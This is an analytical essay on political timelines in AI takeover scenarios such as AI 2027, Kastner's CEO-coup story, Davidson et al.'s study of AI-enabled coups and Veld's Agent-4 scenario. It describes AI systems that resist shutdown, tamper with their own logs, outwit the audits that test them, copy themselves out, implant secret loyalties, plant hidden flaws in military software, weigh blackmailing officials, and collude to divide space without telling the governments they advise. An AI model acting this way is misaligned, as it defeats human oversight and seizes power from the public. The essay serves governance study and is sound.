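For an AI running at 50 times human speed, a 60-day wait is equivalent to 3,000 days, or about eight years. AI 2027 assumes that Agent-5 runs at an average of 200 times human speed in the first half of 2028, which makes those six months equivalent to a century.

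| Period in the scenario | Calendar time | At 50 times human speed | At 200 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for staff security clearances | 60 days | 8 years | 33 years |
| Officials' first access to near-total acceptance of advice | 6 months | 25 years | 100 years |
| Officials' first access to the November 2028 election | 11 months | 46 years | 183 years |
| Officials' first access to the killing in mid-2030 | 30 months | 125 years | 500 years |

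In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, 400,000 copies of an AI called Safer-3 think at 75 times human speed, so they can prepare a great deal during a delay. They keep full research reports ready on the 100 questions officials are most likely to ask, which no human staff could do.

AI 2027 doesn't show that eight years' worth of trust can grow in 60 days. If a Cabinet secretary talks to Agent-5 for two hours a day, they will have talked for 120 hours after 60 days, whether Agent-5 thinks 50 or 200 times faster than a human. Agent-5 also can't learn how a policy has turned out before the policy has had time to take effect.

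AI 2027 accounts for bottlenecks in AI research. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times normal speed, but its algorithms improve only four times faster than they would without AI. This is because experiments need computing power and each extra coder helps less than the one before. AI 2027 gives no similar estimate for politics, where the scarce resource is the attention of busy people. It does note that by mid-2028 Agent-5 has only a few months of real-world experience in most professions, so some humans are still better at niche skills.

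### Which delays survive

In the race ending, some delays persist even after superintelligence arrives. New medicines move through the Food and Drug Administration at a record pace that is "still excruciatingly slow". Officials' trust grows gradually as they see one good result after another. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, but it waits because a failed coup could lose it everything, and starting to colonise space a few years later would make almost no difference to it. It therefore cares more about reliability than speed. Consensus-1 is patient for the same reason.

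Agent-5's patience makes the politics more believable, because it can wait for decisions officials are ready to make, while an AI in a hurry would have to push them into ones they might refuse. Because Agent-5 is cautious, readers can't infer much from the scenario's dates about how fast it could have acted.

AI 2027 also shortens other delays, usually giving a reason. In May 2027 everyone who works on OpenBrain's models has to get a security clearance within two months. The government speeds up the process, and OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people who sympathise with AI safety. Losing them does little harm because AI already does most of the work. Purchasing rules slow the military down in 2026, but in 2028 it hands over much more to AI because it fears China. The special economic zones remove the planning rules that would normally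 hold up a factory. AI 2027 assumes that factories switch to making robots about five times faster than they switched to war production in the Second World War.

Fear of China is a good reason for generals to hurry, but it explains the zones less well, because someone must have the authority to waive the rules. In the United States that would presumably involve Congress, state governments and local councils, and "AI 2027" doesn't describe any of them agreeing. No legislature approves the 2029 deal with China either, and the subpoenas of October 2027 have no visible consequences.

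The race ending also leaves out the presidential election of November 2028. By the time of the deal with China, a new president could have been in office for months, with a new Cabinet. Agent-5 might cope easily, since it already advises leading members of Congress and would presumably know the winner. But a new administration is one of the few regular occasions when hundreds of people consider whether to keep their predecessors' advisers, and a challenger could have campaigned on switching Agent-5 off.

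### The slowdown ending: one company and a fair election

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to slow down and OpenBrain cuts off the Agent-4 copies' access to their shared memory. Researchers question isolated copies, catch them in contradictory lies and shut Agent-4 down. They then train more transparent systems, Safer-1 to Safer-4.

The pause eliminates OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent, so in November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. He closes the advanced AI projects of the five largest trailing American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. Officials had sketched this as a contingency plan in August, about three months earlier.

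AI 2027 acknowledges that this step could take far longer, and that resistance from the companies would create a huge "political and legal nightmare". In the scenario, the chief executives agree to the plan. The companies don't sue, they accept token payments for their computers, and their leaders get seats in the merged project. This explains the step better than many scenarios do, but it requires five companies to give up the most valuable technology in the world within weeks. Angry shareholders could also go to court even if the executives kept their word.

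The merged project's larger Oversight Committee has five to ten tech executives and five to ten officials, including the President. A few members consider giving the AIs a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group, but they decide to wait. The committee makes every member's conversations with the AIs visible to all the others, to stop members from using the AIs to plot against one another.

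The slowdown ending allows more time to make the AI trustworthy, but officials come to depend on it, and it gains influence, about as quickly as in the race ending. In February 2028, OpenBrain's chief executive consults Safer-3 on most decisions, and the President consults it on foreign affairs. By June, four months later, American delegates at a summit with China wear earpieces to hear Safer-4's advice, and the AIs on both sides effectively steer the talks.

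The presidential election keeps its normal date, and the committee has to decide who may use the AI, which is the best campaign adviser in the world. Its members support different candidates and can see each other's requests, so nobody can get help in secret. They give both major parties equal access, partly out of principle and partly because somebody would probably expose any other arrangement. The Vice President trails badly in March, leads by five points in September and wins easily in November.

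AI 2027 describes the election as mostly fair, but in May OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4 to the public with secret instructions to improve people's feelings about AI. Giving both candidates equal help with speeches would hardly make up for this if one of them belongs to the administration that developed the AI. AI 2027 attributes the Vice President's recovery to the treaty with China, a slower arms race and greater openness, all of which could plausibly move voters in six months. It doesn't specify how much the secret instructions contributed.

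In the slowdown ending, the Oversight Committee holds the real power but mostly leaves the elected government alone. AI 2027 doesn't expect this to last, because the committee must eventually either give up its power or use the AI to subvert democracy. It suggests that the members would probably have settled among themselves which to do during 2028. Voters could then have elected a president without knowing that this more important question had already been decided.

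### Objections to the politics

*SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a critique that appears with a commenter's replies, reads the scenario mainly as a version of OpenAI's business plan. If the government closes your competitors and lets you absorb their staff and machines, that is "extremely good for you". On this reading, the cautious-looking ending is also the one the leading company would most like to sell to Washington. The commenter, S.K., answers that *AI 2027* explicitly denies mixing prediction with recommendation. *AI 2027* also says that it doesn't endorse many of the choices in either ending.

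That reply is about the motives behind AI 2027, but the criticism is useful even if those motives are pure. A company that stands to gain so much from the merger would lobby for it, which makes an attempt more likely. Yet AI 2027 shows very little resistance from the companies that stand to lose, which would lobby against it.

Readers also disagree about how good Agent-5 is at politics. Some don't expect any AI to become almost magically persuasive in the first few years of a takeoff, or doubt that such a skill would achieve much. The comparison with a typical lobbyist is a fair answer to them. Others find Agent-5's November success surprisingly small, since a president who believes he is winning might turn down China's offer without being manipulated. They have a point, which shows that little of the early plot depends on Agent-5's political skill.

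A more general objection is that humans have had some 300,000 years to become wary of shamans and ambitious leaders. An AI with enough private data might get around that wariness by blackmailing the country's 10,000 most powerful people, but this would be very hard to hide. If each victim had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going public, about ten would. It seems much more sensible for Agent-5 to blackmail perhaps one especially stubborn official, and only when it is extremely sure of not getting caught.

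The plot also depends on officials having no other adviser as good as Agent-5. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, OpenBrain has two strong American competitors only a month behind, so an official who distrusted one AI could ask another.

### Is the technology on schedule?

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario's technical predictions against events, expressing actual progress on each quantity as a percentage of predicted progress. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's, and in July they raised the figure to about 75%. Progress varied by measure. The best score on a well-known coding test was 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%, but OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

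In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of that pace, the same takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, it ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. A government would have two years to respond instead of one, and if the takeoff happened in the US, there would be a presidential election during it.

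In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough at writing software that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a small further change in August.

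The large change came in November 2026, when METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

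All of these forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In the scenario, OpenBrain builds one in August 2027. The forecasters also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion from METR's report, though he adds that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in a separate METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that measurement is becoming a problem.

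The 75% grade and the five-month lead can both be right, because the grade covers many quantities, including company valuations and test scores, while the lead concerns how much AI speeds up research at one company. The lead matters more for the political timeline because automated research produces Agent-4 and Agent-5 in the scenario.

None of this tests the political dates, most of which lie in 2027 or later. AI 2027 also describes the pace of 2027 itself as very uncertain, and says the year's progress could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At the slow end, it would take five years, a period that includes at least one presidential election. At the fast end, it would take about ten weeks, barely longer than the scenario's two-month deadline for security clearances.

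In AI 2027, the White House has six months between first seeing a dangerous model and understanding what it means. If AI research stays five months ahead of the scenario while officials learn at the same speed as in the story, the White House will lose most of that time.

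## People who use AI to take power

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a few members of the Oversight Committee consider making the AIs secretly loyal to themselves but decide to wait. In Alex Kastner's scenario *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, published by the AI Futures Project in October 2025, a chief executive goes ahead with a similar plan. The scenario reuses the fictional company OpenBrain, its series of AIs and the fast takeoff of 2027. In this version, OpenBrain can give its AIs the goals it intends, and its chief executive uses this to make them serve him.

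Kastner assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they want, but that nobody can confidently check afterwards which goals it has. He also assumes that one company has a commanding lead and a power-hungry chief executive. He admits some tension between the first two assumptions, since a developer who can't inspect an AI's goals has no good way to know that the training worked. The chief executive couldn't tell an AI that serves him from one that is using him and will turn on him later, so he would have to be unreasonably confident to use it to take power. Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at 2% to 20%, assuming AI doesn't take over by itself.

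### The loyalty comes before the oversight

By July 2027 OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of AI coders that outperform humans, and its chief executive thinks superintelligence is close. Government officials still see AI as a powerful but fairly normal technology. The chief executive expects them to realise soon that it is more than that, and then to nationalise the company, regulate it out of existence or use AI for their own political ends. He founded OpenBrain hoping to cure cancer and fix the climate, and he also likes being in control. For both reasons, he wants to keep the government out. He starts to discuss his options with an AI assistant that never refuses a request and keeps no record.

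In August the White House begins to understand what is happening. The chief executive briefs officials every week, hears growing calls for oversight, and feels that he is running out of time. He orders the assistant to subvert OpenBrain's training process so that the next system, Agent-4, secretly serves him while appearing to follow the company's official rules. He puts off deciding what to use Agent-4 for.

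Later in 2027, the President signs an executive order that creates an Oversight Committee of officials and company representatives. The chief executive loses his special access and has only one vote among several. Some of the other members think about taking more power for themselves, but Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. It also helps to build Agent-5 and gives it the same loyalty.

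If the committee starts work in October, as it does in *AI 2027*, the government is about two months late. Even an executive order, one of the fastest tools a government has, is too slow here, because the decisive act took place inside a company before anyone outside had a reason to look. Kastner thinks a sufficiently worried government could stop this kind of plot, and more easily than it could stop AIs from developing bad goals of their own. It would need to see what goes on inside the companies and have tamper-proof oversight of everyone who works there, including the chief executive. It would need both before August 2027, when most of its officials have only just begun to take the subject seriously.

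### Fifteen months to an election

| Step in Kastner's scenario | Date | Time since the AI became loyal |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive explores the plan | July 2027 | 1 month before |
| OpenBrain's next AI secretly serves him | August 2027 | 0 |
| The government creates an Oversight Committee | Later in 2027 | Up to 4 months |
| The President merges rival projects into OpenBrain | Early 2028 | Roughly 5 to 8 months |
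| An ally wins the presidency | November 2028 | 15 months |
| The ally takes office | January 2029 | 17 months |
| The chief executive rules from behind the throne | No date | More than 17 months |

In early 2028 OpenBrain's American rivals are three to six months behind. Their AIs compete with Agent-5 for influence and make it harder for Agent-5 to act undetected. Agent-5 and the committee lobby for a single national project, citing China as the reason, and the President uses the Defense Production Act much as he does in *AI 2027*. Officials present the merger as an equal partnership. Kastner mentions that OpenBrain could also get rid of its rivals without the President, by outbidding them for new chips, using the chips to build better AIs, and using the extra revenue to outbid them again. He doesn't say how long that would take.

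For the rest of 2028, Agent-5 helps the chief executive become more popular by advising him on his clothes, speeches and posts. It advises every other ambitious person too, but it gives better help to him and his allies, and slightly worse help to his rivals at pivotal moments. By then it runs the ranking algorithms of most social media sites, or at least writes the code for them, and it promotes good stories about him and demotes bad ones. In November, a member of the outgoing administration who is close to him wins the presidency and makes him a special adviser.

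The chief executive in this story gets what he needs from an executive order he didn't want, an existing statute, a regular election and an advisory job that needs no Senate vote. Nobody cancels an election, amends the constitution or breaks a law in public. The usual objection to fast scenarios, that the author has forgotten how long it takes to pass a law, therefore mostly doesn't apply to this one. The exception is the merger, which is as open to lawsuits here as it is in *AI 2027*.

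He is lucky with the timing, though, because he gains a loyal AI 15 months before a presidential election, about the right time to start working on one. If he gained it in August 2029 instead, he would have to wait 39 months for an election. Kastner says the core of the scenario should carry over to other timelines. Most of it does, but this part doesn't, because election dates are fixed.

Kastner describes how a chief executive could become president in the middle of a term, inspired by Gerald Ford's path to the office. The vice president resigns over a scandal that Agent-5 has found or invented, the President nominates the chief executive as the replacement, and the President is then removed. In Ford's case, Vice President Agnew resigned in October 1973, Congress took eight weeks to confirm Ford, and President Nixon resigned the following August. The whole sequence took ten months without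 anyone directing it. An AI that advised the President and most of Congress might manage it faster, but both houses would still have to vote on making the head of the world's most powerful company vice president.

Much of the speed comes from the chief executive's starting position. Before he has done anything wrong, he already meets officials every week and controls an AI that is the best adviser in the world. He therefore has access from the start and needs almost no extra effort to offer advice that officials trust. An unknown person with the same AI would have to spend years to gain that access.

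His last position looks weaker than the earlier ones. Kastner compares the advisory post to the one Elon Musk held at the start of President Trump's second term. Musk left after about four months and was quarrelling with the president in public within days. An adviser can steer a president but not control him, because the influence lasts only as long as the president wants it to. Kastner's chief executive therefore gradually replaces the people around the president with his own. He also has a fallback. Armed forces tend to adopt AI slowly, and the Pentagon was reluctant to let Agent-5 into its weapons, but it did ask Agent-5 to develop simpler AIs for them, and Agent-5 left hidden flaws in these that it could use later. If influence becomes control on any particular date in this scenario, it is probably when Agent-5 plants those flaws in late 2028, and the election only adds to that control.

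After that he rules like a shogun, with the President as a ceremonial emperor. Chinese diplomats negotiate with him first. Congress passes a disastrous law and backs down when he urges it to. The public learns who is really in charge through jokes and memes, on a schedule Agent-5 chose to minimize outcry. Kastner considers a military coup possible at this stage but thinks it would cause needless turmoil, even with a superintelligence's help.

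### Would the losers notice?

Some readers doubted that the covert part of the plan could go unnoticed. They argued that people fight hard over who holds power, and that nobody can shift the balance very far without the losing side noticing. One compared Agent-5's position to TikTok's. A few years ago TikTok could choose what a huge number of Americans saw, but it probably couldn't have put a candidate friendly to the Chinese Communist Party into office.

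The same reader guessed that subtle manipulation could multiply the odds of success by ten at most. The effect of such a factor depends on the starting point:

new odds = old odds × 10

| Chance without manipulation | Chance with odds ten times better |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 53% |

A chief executive with one chance in a thousand of becoming the country's real ruler would still be very likely to fail if manipulation improved his odds tenfold. If he started with one chance in ten, the same improvement would make him slightly more likely to succeed than fail, but the original 10% chance would be more worrying than the manipulation.

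Kastner replied that Agent-5 can tailor its nudges to each individual and coordinate them across the whole internet. It may need only the political skill of the best humans if it also knows what every important person wants. He added that the chief executive already has prestige and power, can take credit for the new medicines and gadgets that Agent-5 produces, and might have risen quite far without cheating, given luck and some political talent. The sceptical reader conceded that this kind of manipulation would probably work if the AI were wildly better than humans at politics, which is how *AI 2027* rates Agent-5 by December 2027.

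The reply is convincing about the election but less so about the personality cult. A candidate from the outgoing administration already has a decent chance, and American presidential elections can be very close. About 43,000 votes in three states decided the 2020 election. Changing a small number of votes in the right states could be enough, even though in one experiment a chatbot that covertly argued with people for eight weeks barely moved their opinions. Turning the head of a technology company into a figure whom Congress obeys would take a far larger shift, and Kastner gives no date for it.

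People in the scenario do notice. The heads of the rival companies distrust OpenBrain's chief executive from the start and demand to examine Agent-5 with their own AIs. The government agrees, but Agent-5 outwits the weaker systems and the tests find nothing wrong. After that the rivals, who are in fact envious, sound like conspiracy theorists motivated by envy. For the objection to hold, the losers must also find proof and convince someone with the power to act before the President closes their projects in early 2028.

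### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Kastner drew heavily on *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, April 2025), a study from the research institute Forethought. Tom Davidson had mostly worked on takeoff speeds before he turned to coups, according to AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). The study concerns AI that beats the best human experts at skills that matter for seizing power, such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. It identifies three factors that would make a coup easier, even in an established democracy.

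Singular loyalty means an AI workforce openly obeys one leader, and it can arise without a conspiracy. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army that rushes to buy robot soldiers because a rival power is arming. The head of state insists that the robots follow his orders, others insist that they follow the law, and the makers train them to do both without settling which comes first. As a result, the robots will carry out illegal orders in some situations. In another example, a popular president fills the executive branch with AIs that put presidential instructions first and make only minimal legal checks. The press protests and officials resign, but the president goes ahead and judges allow it.

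A secret loyalty like the one Kastner's chief executive gives his AIs can pass from one generation of AIs to the next, so a single act inside a company could eventually affect systems that ministries and armies use. Davidson and colleagues note that people can already train AIs to hide their intentions, but the deception is crude and easy to discover. Instilling a secret loyalty would also take a lot of technical work, which is hard to hide from human engineers. Davidson and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as AIs take over the engineering.

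Exclusive access means that a few people can use much better AI than everyone else. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and the faster AI improves, the bigger the advantage this gives them. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone produces as much progress as three recent years. ChatGPT came out roughly three years after GPT-2, a model that could barely keep to a subject. A chief executive with a four-month lead might therefore plot to take power using AI as far ahead of the investigating authorities' AI as ChatGPT was of GPT-2.

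These advantages reinforce one another. A leader with exclusive access can ask the AI how to insert a secret loyalty, or which military systems would obey an illegal order. A secretly loyal AI can give its master full help and everyone else slightly worse help, so the master has exclusive access to its full abilities even when the whole country uses the same product.

### What AI labour would replace

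Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and has to keep enough of them on his side. Davidson and colleagues argue that this need spreads power through society, and that AI could remove it. This is the paper's most important claim for political timing, because a plotter who no longer had to recruit anyone would skip the slow and dangerous part of most plots.

They give a rough estimate of how much labour could be available. By 2030 the largest AI company might have about 10²³ calculations per second at its disposal. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as the brain, then:

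number of human-level AIs = 10²³ / 10¹⁷ to 10²³ / 10¹³ = 1 million to 10 billion

An AI can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while an average American works about 1,800, so Davidson and colleagues multiply by nearly five and get the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion workers. The range is very wide, but even its low end exceeds the US federal government's entire civilian and military staff of somewhat over 3 million people.

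A huge AI workforce in a data centre can plan a coup, but it can't guard a bridge or refuse to process a judge's pension until someone deploys it in the army or the ministry. Singular and secret loyalties are most dangerous after such deployment. Davidson and colleagues don't expect full automation to happen overnight, but they think rivalry between states, or an emergency such as a war or pandemic, could lead to a rushed deployment with few checks. The slow step would then be buying the machines, which a government might do openly and for ordinary reasons, years before anyone misused them.

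Exclusive access avoids this delay. Someone with a large enough lead could hack the robots the army already has, or build their own weapons without human staff who might reveal the plan. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from stepping in.

They also mention, without judging how plausible it is, that a company might outgrow the state and buy everything legally. That would be slow even if the company grew very fast. If it made up 1% of the economy and grew by 50% a year while everything else grew by 5%, it would need about 13 years to reach half of the economy, and voters could object in at least three presidential elections during that time.

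### Coups take hours and backsliding takes years

Davidson and colleagues distinguish coups by force from backsliding, in which people who already hold office dismantle the checks on their own power. AI could help with both, but they take very different amounts of time.

The visible part of a military coup is short whether or not it works. Soviet hardliners moved against Mikhail Gorbachev on 19 August 1991 and had lost by 21 August, after important units failed to storm the Russian parliament building. When South Korea's president declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, lawmakers pushed past soldiers who seemed reluctant to stop them, voted it down in under three hours, and forced him to lift it about six hours after declaring it. In both cases the plotters had the formal authority to give orders, but they failed because the troops hesitated to carry them out.

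AI could hardly make a coup shorter than that, but it would take away the hesitation. Robots that put a commander's orders above the law would have cleared the South Korean parliament before the vote. In an illustration that Davidson and colleagues set in 2030, the head of a national AI project has spent an unstated period making all of the army's systems loyal to him. When he disagrees with the president about a war, combat robots surround the White House, and the generals can only watch. The seizure seems to take less than a day. The preparation includes replacing the project's researchers, building several generations of AI and equipping the US military with the results. Even a government in a hurry would need years to equip the military.

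Backsliding is slower because it uses the law. Hugo Chávez won the Venezuelan presidency in December 1998 and had a new constitution within a year. He added 12 judges to the Supreme Court in 2004, lost a referendum on abolishing term limits in 2007 and won one in 2009, a little over ten years after his first election. More drafting labour wouldn't have helped him much, since he wrote a whole constitution in a few months with human lawyers but had to wait for voters.

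But Chávez also met resistance that AI labour could break. Employees of the state oil company went on strike in December 2002 and cut the country's main source of income. The government fired about 18,000 of them and took months to restore most of the production. With AI systems that could do the same jobs, it might have replaced them in a week, and employees who knew this beforehand would perhaps have stayed at work. Davidson and colleagues expect strikes and civil disobedience to lose much of their force for this reason.

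The "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973 is an example of officials refusing an order. President Nixon told his attorney general to fire the prosecutor who was investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the third in line fired the prosecutor that evening. The refusals delayed Nixon by only a few hours, but they led to a public outcry that forced him to accept a new prosecutor within two weeks and helped end his presidency ten months later. An AI attorney general that obeyed the President would have spared him the delay and, more importantly, the outcry.

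AI labour would probably speed up some parts of democratic backsliding more than others. A president could replace reluctant officials in weeks instead of years, and have the AI search the constitution for loopholes overnight. Elections and referendums would still take place on schedule unless the president could cancel them, and trying to cancel them would look much more like a coup and attract as much publicity as one.

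### Why a president may get further than a chief executive

Davidson and colleagues name company leaders, heads of state and military officers as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, but they give no probabilities. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, gives a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up in control of humanity's future. This estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AIs reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. Someone who thought there was only a 50% chance that both assumptions hold would have to halve the figure.

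Routes led only by the head of an AI company make up about 8 of the 23 percentage points. A company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and the leader of a democracy who teams up with a leading AI company. nonplus describes the numbers as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, with wide ranges, so the order of the routes is more reliable than the percentages.

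The 8% falls inside the AI Futures Project's range of 2% to 20%, although the two don't measure quite the same thing. The reason for the 8% also fits Kastner's scenario well. The chief executive in that scenario wins only because he acts before the government looks and then keeps it from seeing anything for more than a year.

How likely a government is to notice a takeover attempt in time depends heavily on takeoff speed. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observes that the leading AI companies have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. In a fast takeoff, even a lead of a few months could leave the police and the army entirely dependent on one company's AI for protection, including from that same AI. Or the company could keep its best systems to itself and develop weapons that threaten the US military. Officials would know about the contracts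 in the first case, but in the second they might see nothing unusual until very late, so Cotra wants to require companies to sell any model that they use internally.

A reader of Cotra's essay thinks it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise the companies, and that the executive branch would then decide what the AIs are loyal to. That would stop the chief executive and strengthen the president. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that human limitations constrained every earlier expansion of presidential power, and that AI removes those limitations. A president also starts much closer to taking power than Kastner's chief executive. He commands the army, appoints senior officials and can demand access to the best AI on national security grounds, so he can skip the months of winning trust and go straight to removing the people who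 could reverse his decisions.

Congress and the courts are the obvious institutions to stop someone using AI to take power, but they would be working with ordinary human staff. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's co-authors, favoured giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. Davidson and colleagues add that armies should buy their AI from more than one supplier, and that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. They want these rules in place before AI can meaningfully help a plotter. A legislature would have to pass most of the rules at its normal speed, perhaps against the wishes of the president who would have to sign them.

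## International deals made in weeks or in years

An agreement between states needs at least two governments to say yes, so it should take longer than anything a president can order alone. Two scenarios linked to the AI Futures Project disagree by years about how much longer. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, by Steven Veld and colleagues, the United States and China sign an arms control treaty less than twelve weeks after a leak to a newspaper. In *AI 2040*, they don't make a deal until 2029, and superintelligence waits until 2040. (*AI 2027* also has a US–China deal in 2029, but by then AIs are steering both governments.)

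### From a leak to a treaty in under twelve weeks

Veld keeps the timeline of *AI 2027* but gives OpenBrain two close American rivals, which merge under the name Elaris Labs. The misaligned Agent-4 fights back when people try to shut it down. The US government is somewhat more competent than in *AI 2027*, and AI persuasion matters more.

| Date | Step | Time since the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks the memo about Agent-4 | 0 |
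| Late October | The President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down | Up to 3 weeks |
| 5 November | Agent-4 spreads copies of itself and appeals to leaders of several dozen countries | 26 days |
| By the end of November | More than a dozen governments are using it | Up to 51 days |
| 4 December | Iranian drones strike an American company's data centre | 55 days |
| By the end of December | The US, China and a few others sign a treaty | Up to 82 days |
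| Spring 2028 | Factories deliver the first treaty-compliant chips | 5 to 8 months |
| End of 2028 | Most of the world's AI chips run the AI that enforces the treaty | Nearly 15 months |

The shutdown order is the easiest of these steps to believe, because it requires only one person to give one order to one company in the middle of a scandal. After the leak, the President has Agent-4 and Elaris's AI, Elara-3, examine each other under the supervision of the Department of Energy. In about a week they run hundreds of tests that human researchers would have needed months to devise. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its own logs, but the White House won't keep running an AI that is more likely than not misaligned. A few months earlier, after an AI's careless software update killed four hospital patients, Congress passed a bill that gave the department access to the companies'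 models. It passed the bill quickly because members had already debated it for a long time.

By the time of the order, Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. When the Chinese company DeepCent decides to freeze that copy too, Agent-4 hides more copies around the world. In November it posts itself online, where any government with enough computing power can download it. Washington threatens trade restrictions against countries that use it, and offers to share 15% of America's AI computing power among countries that admit US inspectors to their data centres. Russia, India, Brazil and others refuse and start using Agent-4, cautiously at first.

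Agent-4 therefore gains access to these governments on 5 November and limited trust within about three weeks. By December it is steering some of them, but it puts its chance of a takeover at only 10%, so it settles for a deal. Agent-4, its Chinese partner Deep-2 and Elara-3 secretly divide outer space among themselves, and they design Consensus-1, the AI that will enforce the treaty, to uphold the division. Elara-3 tells the White House, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 don't tell the governments they advise. Humanity permanently loses three-quarters of space once Consensus-1 runs most AI chips, about fourteen months after Agent-4's first appeal.

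### Why the leaders hurry

In Veld's scenario, leaders hurry mostly because they are afraid. Agent-4 warns them that the United States will have superintelligence within a year and then dominate everyone else. They can either run Agent-4 on their own machines and unplug it whenever they like, or fall behind the countries that do. The American offer gives them access to an AI that somebody else controls. The United States and China could give up Agent-4 because each had another strong AI, while Brazil and Pakistan have none. Agent-4 also hints to some leaders that it could help them personally.

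It then makes their problems worse by helping hackers and terrorist groups, and the governments that let it run their cyberdefence and policing see crime fall sharply. In December the main fear becomes nuclear war. Russia and China warn that further American progress in AI could justify a nuclear response, and Elara-3 persuades the US government to negotiate. From then on, the AIs advising the main powers all favour the same treaty. Veld's commentary adds that the leaders think the treaty is much narrower than it is, and that they have few alternatives to it besides war.

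Fear is a better explanation for countries deciding quickly to use an AI than for their installing it quickly. A ministry could plausibly try out a downloaded AI within three weeks. But in that time many countries also put Agent-4 in charge of targeting for drone swarms and cruise missiles, which would require engineers to connect it to the weapons and officers to test the result. The plot doesn't need this step, because Agent-4 hacks the military software of countries that don't hand over control.

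### Weeks for the signatures, a year for the chips

The treaty takes effect on January 1, 2028, at most a few weeks after the talks begin. Veld mentions no ratification vote. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can avoid that vote by making an executive agreement, but a successor can drop it more easily.

Manufacturing takes longer, because Consensus-1 needs chips that can run nothing else and industry hasn't yet sped up the way research has. Even the AIs expect to need nearly a year to make enough of these chips. In the meantime, governments enforce the treaty by switching off roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power and cutting the fast connections between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a new AI on them. Companies had been using only 13% of that computing power to serve customers, so customers lose less than the 90%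 suggests, but the economy is still in disarray and some people talk of leaving the treaty.

This is a sensible way to combine fast politics with slow engineering. Governments can agree in weeks on a rule that a building must have no power, because an inspector can see whether it does, and they can replace the rule when something better is ready. But Veld notes that the early measures work only because people invested in them beforehand.

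### A deal that waits for an election

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* in July 2026 and calls the course it recommends Plan A. Lead author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread AI development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Hamamoto's guide for business readers, *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), goes through the plan's yearly chapters.

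| Year | What happens in Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Congress passes an AI Transparency Act that changes little |
| 2028 | AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election |
| 2029 | The President proposes a deal and China accepts; both count their chips and pause new training |
| 2030 | AI research restarts under shared rules |
| 2035 | AI matches the best human experts in every field, and both countries pause again |
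| 2040 | Regulators allow a careful advance to superintelligence |

Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in about 2030. Eli Lifland, a co-author, estimates that going from an automated coder to an AI capable of takeover would take about six years under Plan A, compared with one year in an all-out race. Institutions would have about six times as long to notice problems and respond.

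The deal's first-year measures are deliberately crude. Large data centre owners and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. Companies stop training new models but keep running existing ones, while technicians install devices that can detect forbidden training. By the end of 2029, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power, and most of the world has joined the deal.

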